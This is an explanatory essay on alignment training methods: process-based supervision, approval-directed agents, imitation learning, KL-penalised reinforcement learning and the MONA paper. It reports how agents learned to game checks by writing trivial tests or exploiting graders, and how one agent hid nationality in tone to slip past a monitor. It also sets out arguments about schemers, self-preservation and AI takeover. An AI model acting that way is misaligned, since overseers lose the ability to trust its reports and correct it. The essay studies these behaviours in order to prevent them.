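$$\tilde A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad 1-\epsilon\le w_t\le 1+\epsilon$$

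where $\epsilon$ is less than 1 and the weights average 1 over the attempt. An action gets more favourable treatment if the model would have been more likely to choose it after reading advice drawn from successful attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, this raised a small model's success rate from 74.2% to 86.3%. Training on a similar step signal with no outcome credit reached only 28.1%, compared with 21.9% for the untrained model. (The preprint's figures for the same methods differ slightly from one comparison to another.)

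Since the weights are always positive, a sensible action in a failed attempt still loses credit, though less than a foolish one does. The safety proposal does the reverse and counts only the judgement of the step. The drop to 28.1% when results were left out is poor evidence of how much training on approval would hurt performance, because the signal came from the model's own preferences after it had seen extra information, and no overseer had judged the actions.

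### The case for approval

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an alternative to goal-directed AI in *Approval directed agents*. An AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if it could have found better ones.

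Christiano thought mistakes would do less harm in this arrangement. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. But if Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. Hugh also doesn't have to specify in advance what he wants the distant future to look like, since he can judge new situations as they arise.

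Hugh has to rate sensibly, because Arthur takes consequences into account only through Hugh's opinion of them. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −100 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

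Readers objected that a search for the highest-rated action might find one whose description would brainwash Hugh into approving. Christiano answered that Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals, and that people could strengthen the overseer and the AI together. He also considered whether Arthur might need goals to predict Hugh's ratings well, and hoped that Arthur could choose his internal steps by approval too. That would be hard to do with a large neural network, because nobody can read its internal steps.

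Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) develops a similar idea for machine learning. Ought was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and wanted to divide long tasks into short ones that people understand. To find out whether you should take iron supplements, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each one is relevant and well designed, discard the poor ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate or judge each step. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb telescope to work because they understood the plan and its parts, not because they had watched hundreds of similar telescopes unfold.

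Ought sees two advantages in scoring the steps. It works when results arrive too late to train on, as with forecasts about the next thirty years, and it leaves the system no outcome measure to game. Ought also wants to limit how much unreadable computation happens inside each part, so that little can stay hidden there. The proposal Byrnes describes has no such limit and would let the system think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, as long as it stayed in its sealed environment.

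One reader of the essay doubted that complicated processes are easier to make safe, because a program with thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a system trained for one clear outcome. This worry is reasonable for accidents but less persuasive for deliberate gaming, since a badly designed procedure may fail in strange ways but doesn't try to get around its overseer.

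### What an overseer can't judge

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument you can't understand. If you always reject such proposals, you permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. If you approve the design and then train the AI on how the accelerator performs, you are supervising outcomes again.

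An overseer may also approve of things she only thinks she understands. Byrnes argues that training on audits rewards proposals that look better than they are. He expects the system's explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and sometimes false where the auditor can't check. More generally, grading a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

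Karnofsky replied that a habit of making proposals look good is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes found this fairly convincing. The habit is less dangerous than secretly taking over servers, but it would still be a serious fault in a system whose job is to repair software, because the engineer could approve bad repairs.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Powerful AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect, so a learned model of the overseer would have to judge most of them. Nobody knows what happens when this model's judgements differ from the real overseer's. If the system is inventing new technology, its ideas will baffle the overseer, and an accurate model will reproduce the overseer's confusion.

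### Safe or capable, but not both

Byrnes's main objection in 2023 was that process-based supervision can make an AI safe or capable, but probably not both. If the system does only a little thinking before each proposal, Byrnes doesn't worry that it will suddenly turn on people, but he doubts it can do much useful work. If it thinks for a long time, training rewards it for thinking well, which includes setting subgoals, planning ahead, inventing new strategies and working out how the auditor will react. These are most of the abilities it would need to make a dangerous plan, and its next proposal could be the first step of one.

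It would also need a reason to make one. Byrnes thinks the system would probably come to care about what happens after its next proposal. Auditors approve steps that they expect to turn out well, so a system that wants certain things to happen in the future may often make proposals that auditors like. Training then strengthens those wants for as long as they lead to proposals that auditors approve. The wants could first conflict with approval in a situation where the system can do something irreversible, when a bad score would come too late to help.

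Byrnes feels more strongly about the loss of capability. He asks readers to imagine that, whenever they write an email, they believe the world will end just before they press "send" and that their boss will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. They would not care whether the email worked, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting.

A system scored on its steps would advance a project only as far as its auditor could recognise an advance. Suppose it is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be the right question, but the auditor, who hasn't worked on the design, would have to pick it out from perhaps a million proposals that look just as sensible. The system might also propose buying a copy of a safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor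 can tell whether *she* would be unsure, but not whether the system is, and it has no particular reason to be honest about this. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* notes that expert commentators said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing moves that AlphaGo played, and an auditor who judged its move 37 by ordinary standards would probably have marked it down.

Part of this difficulty is manageable because the proposal needs audits of only a small share of steps, so each audit can be slow. If an auditor checked one step in a thousand and spent thirty times as long on it as a person would have needed to do it, auditing would take only 3% of the time people would need to do the whole project. That is about the share of the work people would do at Barnett and Gillen's thirtyfold speed. Thirty times as long is enough to examine a difficult calculation, but not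 a step that makes sense only to someone who has followed months of earlier work. Byrnes thinks audits would then take almost as much work as redoing the project. The objection is therefore strong for an AI running a large research programme alone, but much weaker for one repairing software that the engineer already knows well.

Karnofsky accepts that the system might still acquire unintended goals, but he thinks this is noticeably less likely than getting a dangerous system by reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. In comments on the Alignment Forum, he says the hope is merely that unintended behaviour might not appear if training doesn't specifically reinforce it. This modest claim is reasonable, because reducing the risk would be worthwhile even if nobody could call the method safe. But the claim doesn't show that the system would lack agency, and Byrnes wants a method that gives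 strong reasons to expect safety.

Byrnes also warns that his view assumes future AI that learns by reinforcement roughly as he thinks a human brain does, and may not apply to language models. That matters because a language model gets much of its knowledge from predicting human text before anyone scores its steps. Karnofsky had discussed a hypothetical system trained almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Byrnes mostly agrees that such a system would plan only in ways and for purposes typical of people, which wouldn't include launching a coup against humanity. He doubts that this training could produce AI powerful enough to transform the world. If it could, he thinks the reassurance would come from the imitation, and that rewarding the system for long stretches of unreadable thinking would weaken that reassurance.

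## Training by imitation alone

Byrnes was largely reassured about a system that learned almost everything from human writing, and the reason lies in how imitation adjusts the weights. Suppose the company with the failing software project has records of engineers repairing other projects. Let $a_t$ be what an engineer did at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything she had seen by then. Training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

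by giving more probability to what the engineer actually did. The formula contains no reward and no score for the step, so it makes no difference whether her repair worked. The network doesn't even act during training. Each situation comes from the record, whatever the network predicted in the one before, so it never gets to try a trick, succeed and have training strengthen the trick.

If engineers respond to persistently failing tests by deleting them one time in 200, the network gets its best training score by giving deletion a probability of 1/200. A network that deleted tests more often would score worse, even if all the remaining tests passed.

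A network that became far better at imitating an engineer would only be a closer copy of her as she was, whereas an engineer who became far cleverer would get better at achieving whatever she wanted. The network would also copy her faults. Yoshua Bengio worries that imitation copies human drives such as self-preservation, and he would prefer a predictor with no stake in outcomes.

### Copying someone who has goals

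Wei Dai's objection to Shah concerns situations that the records don't cover, such as a failure that no recorded engineer ever dealt with. To predict what an engineer would do, the imitator has to work out what would help someone who wants the program to run, and it's hard to see how it could do that without much the same computation that the engineer would perform. Dai added that if the imitator can't do this, it seems more like a tool than an agent.

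Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so an imitator of people would be only partly goal-directed too. He thought this was enough to justify his original claim. This is a good answer to fears of a relentless maximiser, but an engineer who keeps working until her program runs already meets Soares's criterion for wanting it to run, and a good imitator of her would meet it too.

Shah also thought it mattered whose goal it was. If he and his assistant both pursue X, and the assistant follows when he switches to Y, then the assistant was directed at whatever Shah was pursuing. Another participant asked what would make the assistant switch. A network that had learned from records of Shah pursuing X, and then stopped learning, would presumably keep pursuing X unless it had also learned how he chooses his goals. Shah agreed, and said he had been imagining a system that keeps training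 as it watches him. A language model with fixed weights can still take a new goal from its prompt, so some systems can follow a change of goal without continual training, but imitation doesn't guarantee that they will.

Shah replied that an imitator never knows exactly what the person would do. If it has seen her acquire some resource, it will acquire that resource in the same way. When it finds a new kind of resource, it should take the resource only if it is confident that she would, and otherwise watch her for longer or ask. It therefore need not adopt all the instrumental goals that an agent with her aims would have, and Shah predicted that it would be less prone to such goals than people are.

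But this assumes a kind of imitation learning in which the system tracks its own uncertainty and can ask questions. Shah conceded that imitation learning as then practised would just extrapolate somehow. Faced with the new resource, the system might take it, leave it alone or burn it to keep others from having it.

Dai's view has some experimental support. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded reinforcement learning programs as they learned many small tasks from scratch. They then trained a network to predict each recorded action from the observations, actions and rewards that came before it. In one task, an agent has 20 moves to find an unmarked goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It knows its own position, but can discover the goal only by earning a reward there. With its weights frozen, the network explored new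 tasks and improved from one attempt to the next. It also needed less experience to learn than the programs it had copied.

So a system trained only to predict actions came to seek reward in unfamiliar tasks, although training never rewarded it. What it copied depended heavily on the training records. In another task, which involved choosing among ten slot machines, the odd-numbered machines usually paid out in the training records and the even-numbered ones in the test. The network trained on records of other programs learning adapted to the change. A network trained only on expert play did badly, even when the odd-numbered machines kept paying out. *Vintix* (2025) extends the method to continuous actions and produces learning records more easily, by mixing random noise into a demonstrator's choices.

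The result shows that a system can still end up pursuing reward when rewards are left out of the training formula. But these demonstrators were themselves programs for maximising reward, and the tasks were tiny, so we can't infer from it what a copy of an engineer would do.

### Could something inside the imitator take over?

An AI that imitates an engineer and has the same goals might be no more dangerous than the engineer. Training for imitation could instead produce an AI with quite different goals, which would be worse. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of people would cause human extinction.

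They begin with their own argument. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they gained it. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

One critic objected on a forum that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so there is no evidence of what people would do with that chance, and some would surely choose to rule over everyone else. A defender replied that even a tyrant would want somebody left to rule, and that many imitators would exist at once and none would gain such power overnight. The critic agreed that imitation was probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted it would give an AI that much power. His objection still limits the paper's argument, which gives little reason to think imitation would avoid disasters short of extinction.

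Yudkowsky's argument from 2008, which Cohen and Hutter call the Attention Director Argument, goes roughly like this:

1. An imitator predicts what a person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions serve a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first gaining complete control over humanity and its resources.
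5. Whatever directs the imitator's attention will recognise this, and take control.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two premises. They argue that gaining control helps most with long-term goals, whereas a prediction is due almost at once. Their main objection is that the attention director, like anything that chooses between actions, needs some model of what its actions do. A simple model would cover only the calculation that leads to the prediction, while a more complicated one would also cover how that calculation affects the computer's surroundings. Because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on the outside world until it produces an output, both models fit everything that has happened so far. The attention director should therefore settle on the simple model, which doesn't include humanity or anything else outside the calculation. It would then have no reason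 to look for a hardware flaw that let it reach the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the more complicated model would need extra machinery, even though an imitator of people must already know a great deal about the Earth, including its computers. To choose between actions, you need to predict the results of actions you won't take, and the real Earth contains only the ones you do take. The model would therefore have to connect every possible choice to the state of one particular computer, and nothing in the attention director's experience would require that connection.

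This argument seems persuasive for something that has only ever helped to make predictions. It is less persuasive once a scaffold lets the imitator work on a project for weeks, because each output then changes the files it reads next, and its inputs include evidence of its effects on the world. Training would still not have rewarded it for exploiting those effects.

The argument that Cohen and Hutter adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) is about deception. The original paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter complain that people cite it as though it covered every kind of training. Applied to imitation, the argument becomes:

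1. A company trains a neural network to imitate people.
2. One network that would fit the records simulates a person in each situation and reports what she might do. This is a plain imitator.
3. Another network contains a planner with goals of its own, which controls the output. This is a schemer.
4. The planner believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its weights change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
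5. These beliefs are true and planners are natural things for training to find, so such a planner could easily emerge.
6. During training, the planner makes sure that the network imitates well, so that training leaves its weights alone.
7. After training, it uses its outputs to take control.
8. The schemer fits the records as well as the plain imitator does, so training might produce it.

Cohen and Hutter reject the fifth premise because training doesn't produce a belief just because the belief is true. Training favours a planner only because it helps the network predict people. To do that, the planner's model of the world can end when the prediction is output, before the weights change, and it needs no belief about whether the updated network is still the same planner.

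Cohen and Hutter also think the planner can't protect itself in the way the sixth premise requires. To imitate people, the schemer must contain some part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, which they remark a rock could do just as well. The planner's weights would be more useful for improving the prediction, so training should gradually repurpose them for it. The planner can't prevent this, since it can only choose whether to approve, while an update changes a huge number of weights in different directions.

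This objection is strongest if the planner and the imitating part are separate. But if Dai is right, an imitator needs planning machinery anyway to predict people who plan, and the schemer could use the same machinery. Cohen and Hutter reply with the example of a network that names the subject of a picture or the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures only, the network will get worse at recordings, even though the same weights do both jobs. By analogy, the planning machinery should survive while the schemer's use of it fades, though the analogy doesn't guarantee that this will happen before training ends. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

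A later argument from Yudkowsky is closer to Dai's. If an imitator can simulate a person reasoning about how to achieve her goals, it must be able to reason that way itself, and by doing so it might conclude that it should take control of people. Cohen and Hutter say this leaves out a step. Suppose the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and paying bills. This produces a plan inside the imitator, but no computers appear unless something sends the emails. A company that connects the imitator to an email account supplies that step. The plan it then carries out should be one a person would make, with roughly a person's ambition.

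Another argument, from the researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its records, and nobody in them took over the world to make sure of finishing a job. Christiano raised a stranger possibility, that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data is broadcast by intelligent beings who plan to insert a harmful error at the right moment. He thinks this may be correct, but not that it probably is. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same hypothesis without the beings would be simpler and would explain the data equally well.

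The remaining argument comes from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human text treats its situation as the opening of a tale about a superintelligence and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter think somebody would have to set this up on purpose. They add that even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would really take over the world. This is a good answer about world takeover, but a weaker one about smaller kinds of misbehaviour, which human authors do know how to describe.

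### What models learn from text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such writing matters. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model read ordinary text, and another read text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

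They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The bad action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, and Tice and colleagues held back another set to see whether the effect would spread to it.

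| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the bad action 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% is little evidence of a drive for power. The difference between models is more informative. Changing 1% of the training text cut the rate from 45% to 9%, even though the consequences of the models' choices played no part in their training. This fits the view that an imitator's apparent goals come from its demonstrators, and it counts somewhat against the view that prediction by itself leads to the pursuit of resources.

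The effect also lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also asked for good behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI.

Choosing between two written options is very different from persisting with a plan, though, and these models are small. Models' descriptions of their own goals are even weaker evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on models whose bad behaviour had spread well beyond their narrow training. Asked what goal they would pursue if no one were controlling them, some gave answers such as world domination and self-preservation, but the wording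 of the question makes such answers likely.

### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

When developers go on from imitation to reinforcement learning, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $r(x)$ the reward for an output $x$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

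The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence you would expect to gather, on average, that the new policy and not the imitator had produced the output. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the policy starts from what the imitator would do and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. If the imitator gives something a probability of zero, no reward can bring it back.

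Very small probabilities are another matter. Suppose the imitator gives some kind of bad behaviour a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The cheapest way for the new policy to do nothing else is to keep the imitator's relative probabilities within that kind of behaviour and multiply them all by $2^{20}$. The logarithm in the formula is then the same for every output, and the total cost is

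$$\log 2^{20}=20\log 2\approx 13.9\ \text{nats}$$

The policy incurs this penalty, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), only once, however long the behaviour continues. Averaged over a 256-token conversation, it is only about 0.05 nats per token, so a developer who looked at the average could easily miss it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a good imitator will leave openings like this. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, halving a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Any hypothesis about the engineer has a rival in which she behaves exactly the same until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the rival takes $\Delta$ more bits to write, it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$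 times the weight. Until the event happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.

A reinforcement learning system can exploit this by behaving normally until the event and then following the rival hypothesis. If $\Delta$ is 20, the penalty for switching is at most the 14 nats calculated above, even if no engineer would behave that way. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

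The trouble is partly that imitation training penalizes errors in the wrong direction. It keeps the imitator from giving a low probability to things the engineer does, but does much less to stop it from giving a little probability to things she would never do. A policy can therefore match the imitator exactly, and so incur no penalty for departing from it, while still being infinitely far from the engineer by the same measure.

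Cohen and colleagues took Mixtral, an open language model trained without reinforcement learning, and trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay near. Another model scored the student's replies for how positive they were, and that score was the agent's reward. When the agent could diverge from the imitator by a total of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half marks. Almost all the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

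A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 22,000 real conversations would include even one in which a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

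The experiment shows that keeping a system close to an imitator, by the usual measure, doesn't keep it close to what people do. The resulting behavior, a teacher staying silent, was not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm their whole theory. In particular, it didn't test their claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple to describe. Nobody can run the ideal imitator in their proof, either.

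*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a remedy, an imitator that asks for help. The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the engineer that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance that she would delete a test at 10%, 2% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the engineer what to do. As long as the truth about her is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator gives zero probability to anything she would never do, so no finite budget would allow it.

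This is close to the imitator Shah had in mind, but with a mathematical guarantee. The requests for help also become rarer, since the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number over all time. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this, giving a 1-in-1,000 chance of a request at the millionth step. Like the ideal imitator, the method is impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

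### Doing better than the demonstrators

Imitation limits what an AI can do, since a perfect copy of an engineer is only as good as the engineer. A company could still run many copies at high speed, and one forum writer has argued that a faithful simulation of a human alignment researcher would soon amount to a superhuman one. A critic of such plans pointed out that people get better over months of work because their brains change, and that something would have to change the imitator's weights too. If reinforcement learning makes those changes, the argument that pure imitation is safe no longer applies. Laskin and colleagues' network did learn new tasks without changing its weights, but those tasks took a few dozen moves rather than months of research.

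Imitating how a person solves a task may also be harder than solving it in some quite different way. Christiano once called this the only reason to prefer approval to straightforward imitation. Dai thought approval was riskier. People mostly consider sensible actions, so an imitator will too, while a search for the action with the highest predicted approval may choose a strange one whose approval was predicted wrongly. The same search might also find a move that no person would have thought of.

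Reinforcement learning also doesn't need examples of people doing the job well, only a way to score attempts. Uesato and colleagues found that adding it to imitation somewhat reduced the share of wrong answers even in school arithmetic, where good demonstrations are easy to find. The gain should matter more for work that few people can demonstrate. Cohen and colleagues admit that staying close to any imitator limits how far a system can surpass people, and they hope for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

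In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's accuracy, but the model also learned to exploit its grader, a common problem with this kind of training. It did so in 49.8% of cases with the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. A regularisation method called PPR suppressed the cheating and kept the improvement in accuracy, without changing the reward or trying to detect cheating. The paper suggests that PPR discourages cheating across different prompts, so the model finds fewer exploits for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

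## Training for short horizons

Reinforcement learning can make a system more capable than its demonstrators, but it also strengthens any trick that happens to earn reward. Many of the most worrying tricks take several steps, and the early steps lead to reward only later. A developer can stop training from directly strengthening those early steps by shortening the *horizon*, which is how far into the future rewards count towards an action.

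Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step $i$ with the discounted rewards from then until the episode ends at step $T$:

$$G_i=r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T$$

Rewards after the end of the episode don't count at all, whereas the discount factor $\gamma$ gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and at $\gamma=0.9$ it counts for almost nothing. At $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward $r_i$ counts, and the training is myopic.

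Suppose the software-repair system replaces a project's tests with very easy ones on Monday, then gets full marks on Friday for a program that passes them. Ordinary training gives Monday's action part of the credit, so the system becomes more likely to do it again. Myopic training credits Friday's marks only to what the system did on Friday. But this also denies credit to the early steps of good long plans. If the system spent Monday building a tool for tracking down faults, that work would get no credit for the faults the system found with the tool on Friday.

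### Approval in place of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose senior author is Rohin Shah, try to get the good plans back. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and training adds her estimate to the immediate reward. In situation $s_i$, the aim is to choose the action

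$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. She can think as far ahead as she likes, but she must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. This is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent and to the rule Byrnes described, under which later audits never count towards earlier steps.

To see how this differs from ordinary training, suppose a coding system writes tests and then a program, and its final score is the share of those tests that the program passes.

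| Tests it writes | Overseer's approval | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trivial | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training on the final score favours trivial tests over thorough ones, 1.0 to 0.6. MONA rewards the test-writing step based only on approval, so it favours thorough tests, 0.8 to 0.2. It then rewards the system for writing the best program it can for the tests it already has.

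A developer could instead add the approval to the final score and train in the ordinary way. With weight $w$ on the approval, trivial tests score $1.0+0.2w$ and thorough ones score $0.6+0.8w$, so the trivial tests still score higher whenever $w$ is below two-thirds. To choose a safe weight, the developer would have to know how much the system could gain by cheating. Under MONA, the final score is never weighed against the approval of the tests. But if the overseer mistakenly gave the trivial tests 0.9, MONA would favour them too.

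Farquhar and colleagues state this generally as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent can raise the credit for its present action by influencing any later situation or reward in the episode, while a MONA agent can raise it only by influencing the present step. That still includes making the overseer overrate its action.

### The experiments

One of the paper's three test environments closely resembles the invented example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem, and this judgement counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. During training, both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent tried writing correct but very simple tests, followed by poor programs that passed them, but only the ordinary agent learned to do this.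 It earned more reward than the MONA agent during training, but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In another environment, the agent rewrote an invented loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had made the correct decision match the applicant's nationality every time but match cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent could score higher by hinting at nationality in its rewrite. The ordinary agent learned to do this through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's although the figures were identical, and the monitor rarely penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent performed about as well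 as possible without knowing nationality, and the change had little effect on its performance.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the nationality in its tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pass itself hidden messages, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

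The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, which a camera sees, ending the episode. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera, it can push both boxes in and score twice. The researchers computed the agent's policy for different horizons, using approval based on how a well-behaved agent would value each move. The agent did the intended task with a horizon of one step but learned to block the camera with longer horizons. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

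These comparisons isolate the effect of training better than most, because both agents in each environment received the same rewards and differed only in how far back the rewards counted. They show that whether a system learns a multi-step trick can depend on the training method as well as the task. But the language models had only two steps per episode, and the researchers built the environments so that a trick would be available. The researchers also ran a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion, including hints hidden in their bids, but never settled into it, so the auctions couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

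A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), used the released data to confirm that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the agent with perfect approval in none. It then tested approval from learned overseers. In small pilot runs, the best of these also produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The paper attributes this to too little optimisation. Because the agent seldom managed to push a box into the hole, the result doesn't really show whether it would cheat, so learned approval remains the difficult part.

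### Keeping results out of the approval

Trying to improve the approval by checking what an action leads to can bring back the unwanted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues found this with the loan applications. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. The agent soon learned to put nationality into its tone again, because that helped the frozen copy score well. Estimating a step's value from repeated completions, as some mathematics researchers do, has the same weakness.

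Approval is safest when the overseer bases it on whether an action would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out anything she couldn't carry through. She can allow more by predicting how useful the action will be when the agent continues, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. She could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on how well the action will turn out. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect it to produce a high score and bet accordingly, which would lead the overseer to reward the trick unknowingly.

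Even with ideal approval of this sort, MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, so whoever judges the program has to notice this. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA only removes an incentive for long schemes. A model may already have a character that inclines it towards them, even if this stage of training doesn't encourage them.

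### When the horizon is longer than it looks

Developers can also be wrong about how short their training horizon is. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the developers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, this period can't be longer than six months, because consequences after July can't affect the updates.

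Training that looks extremely myopic can easily produce a model that is not myopic. Language models are scored on one word at a time, but as Carlsmith points out, the computation a model does at one word also feeds into its predictions of later words, so training favours computation that helps with those too.

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why training usually doesn't favor long-term plans, even when giving up a little reward now would earn more later. Suppose a network could make the next question easier by giving a slightly worse answer to this one. The worse answer counts against whatever part of the network produced it. The good answer to the next question strengthens every part that helped produce it, including parts that did nothing to make the question easier. Those parts benefit without being penalized for the worse answer, so the sacrifice tends to die out.

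Demski had long assumed that systems tend towards *full agency*, using every available way to influence what they care about. He came to think that learning usually produces *partial agency*, which ignores some of these ways. For example, a learner should make its beliefs match the world by changing the beliefs, without altering the facts to make them true. This is encouraging for anyone who wants myopic systems, because it suggests they are a normal product of learning rather than an unstable exception.

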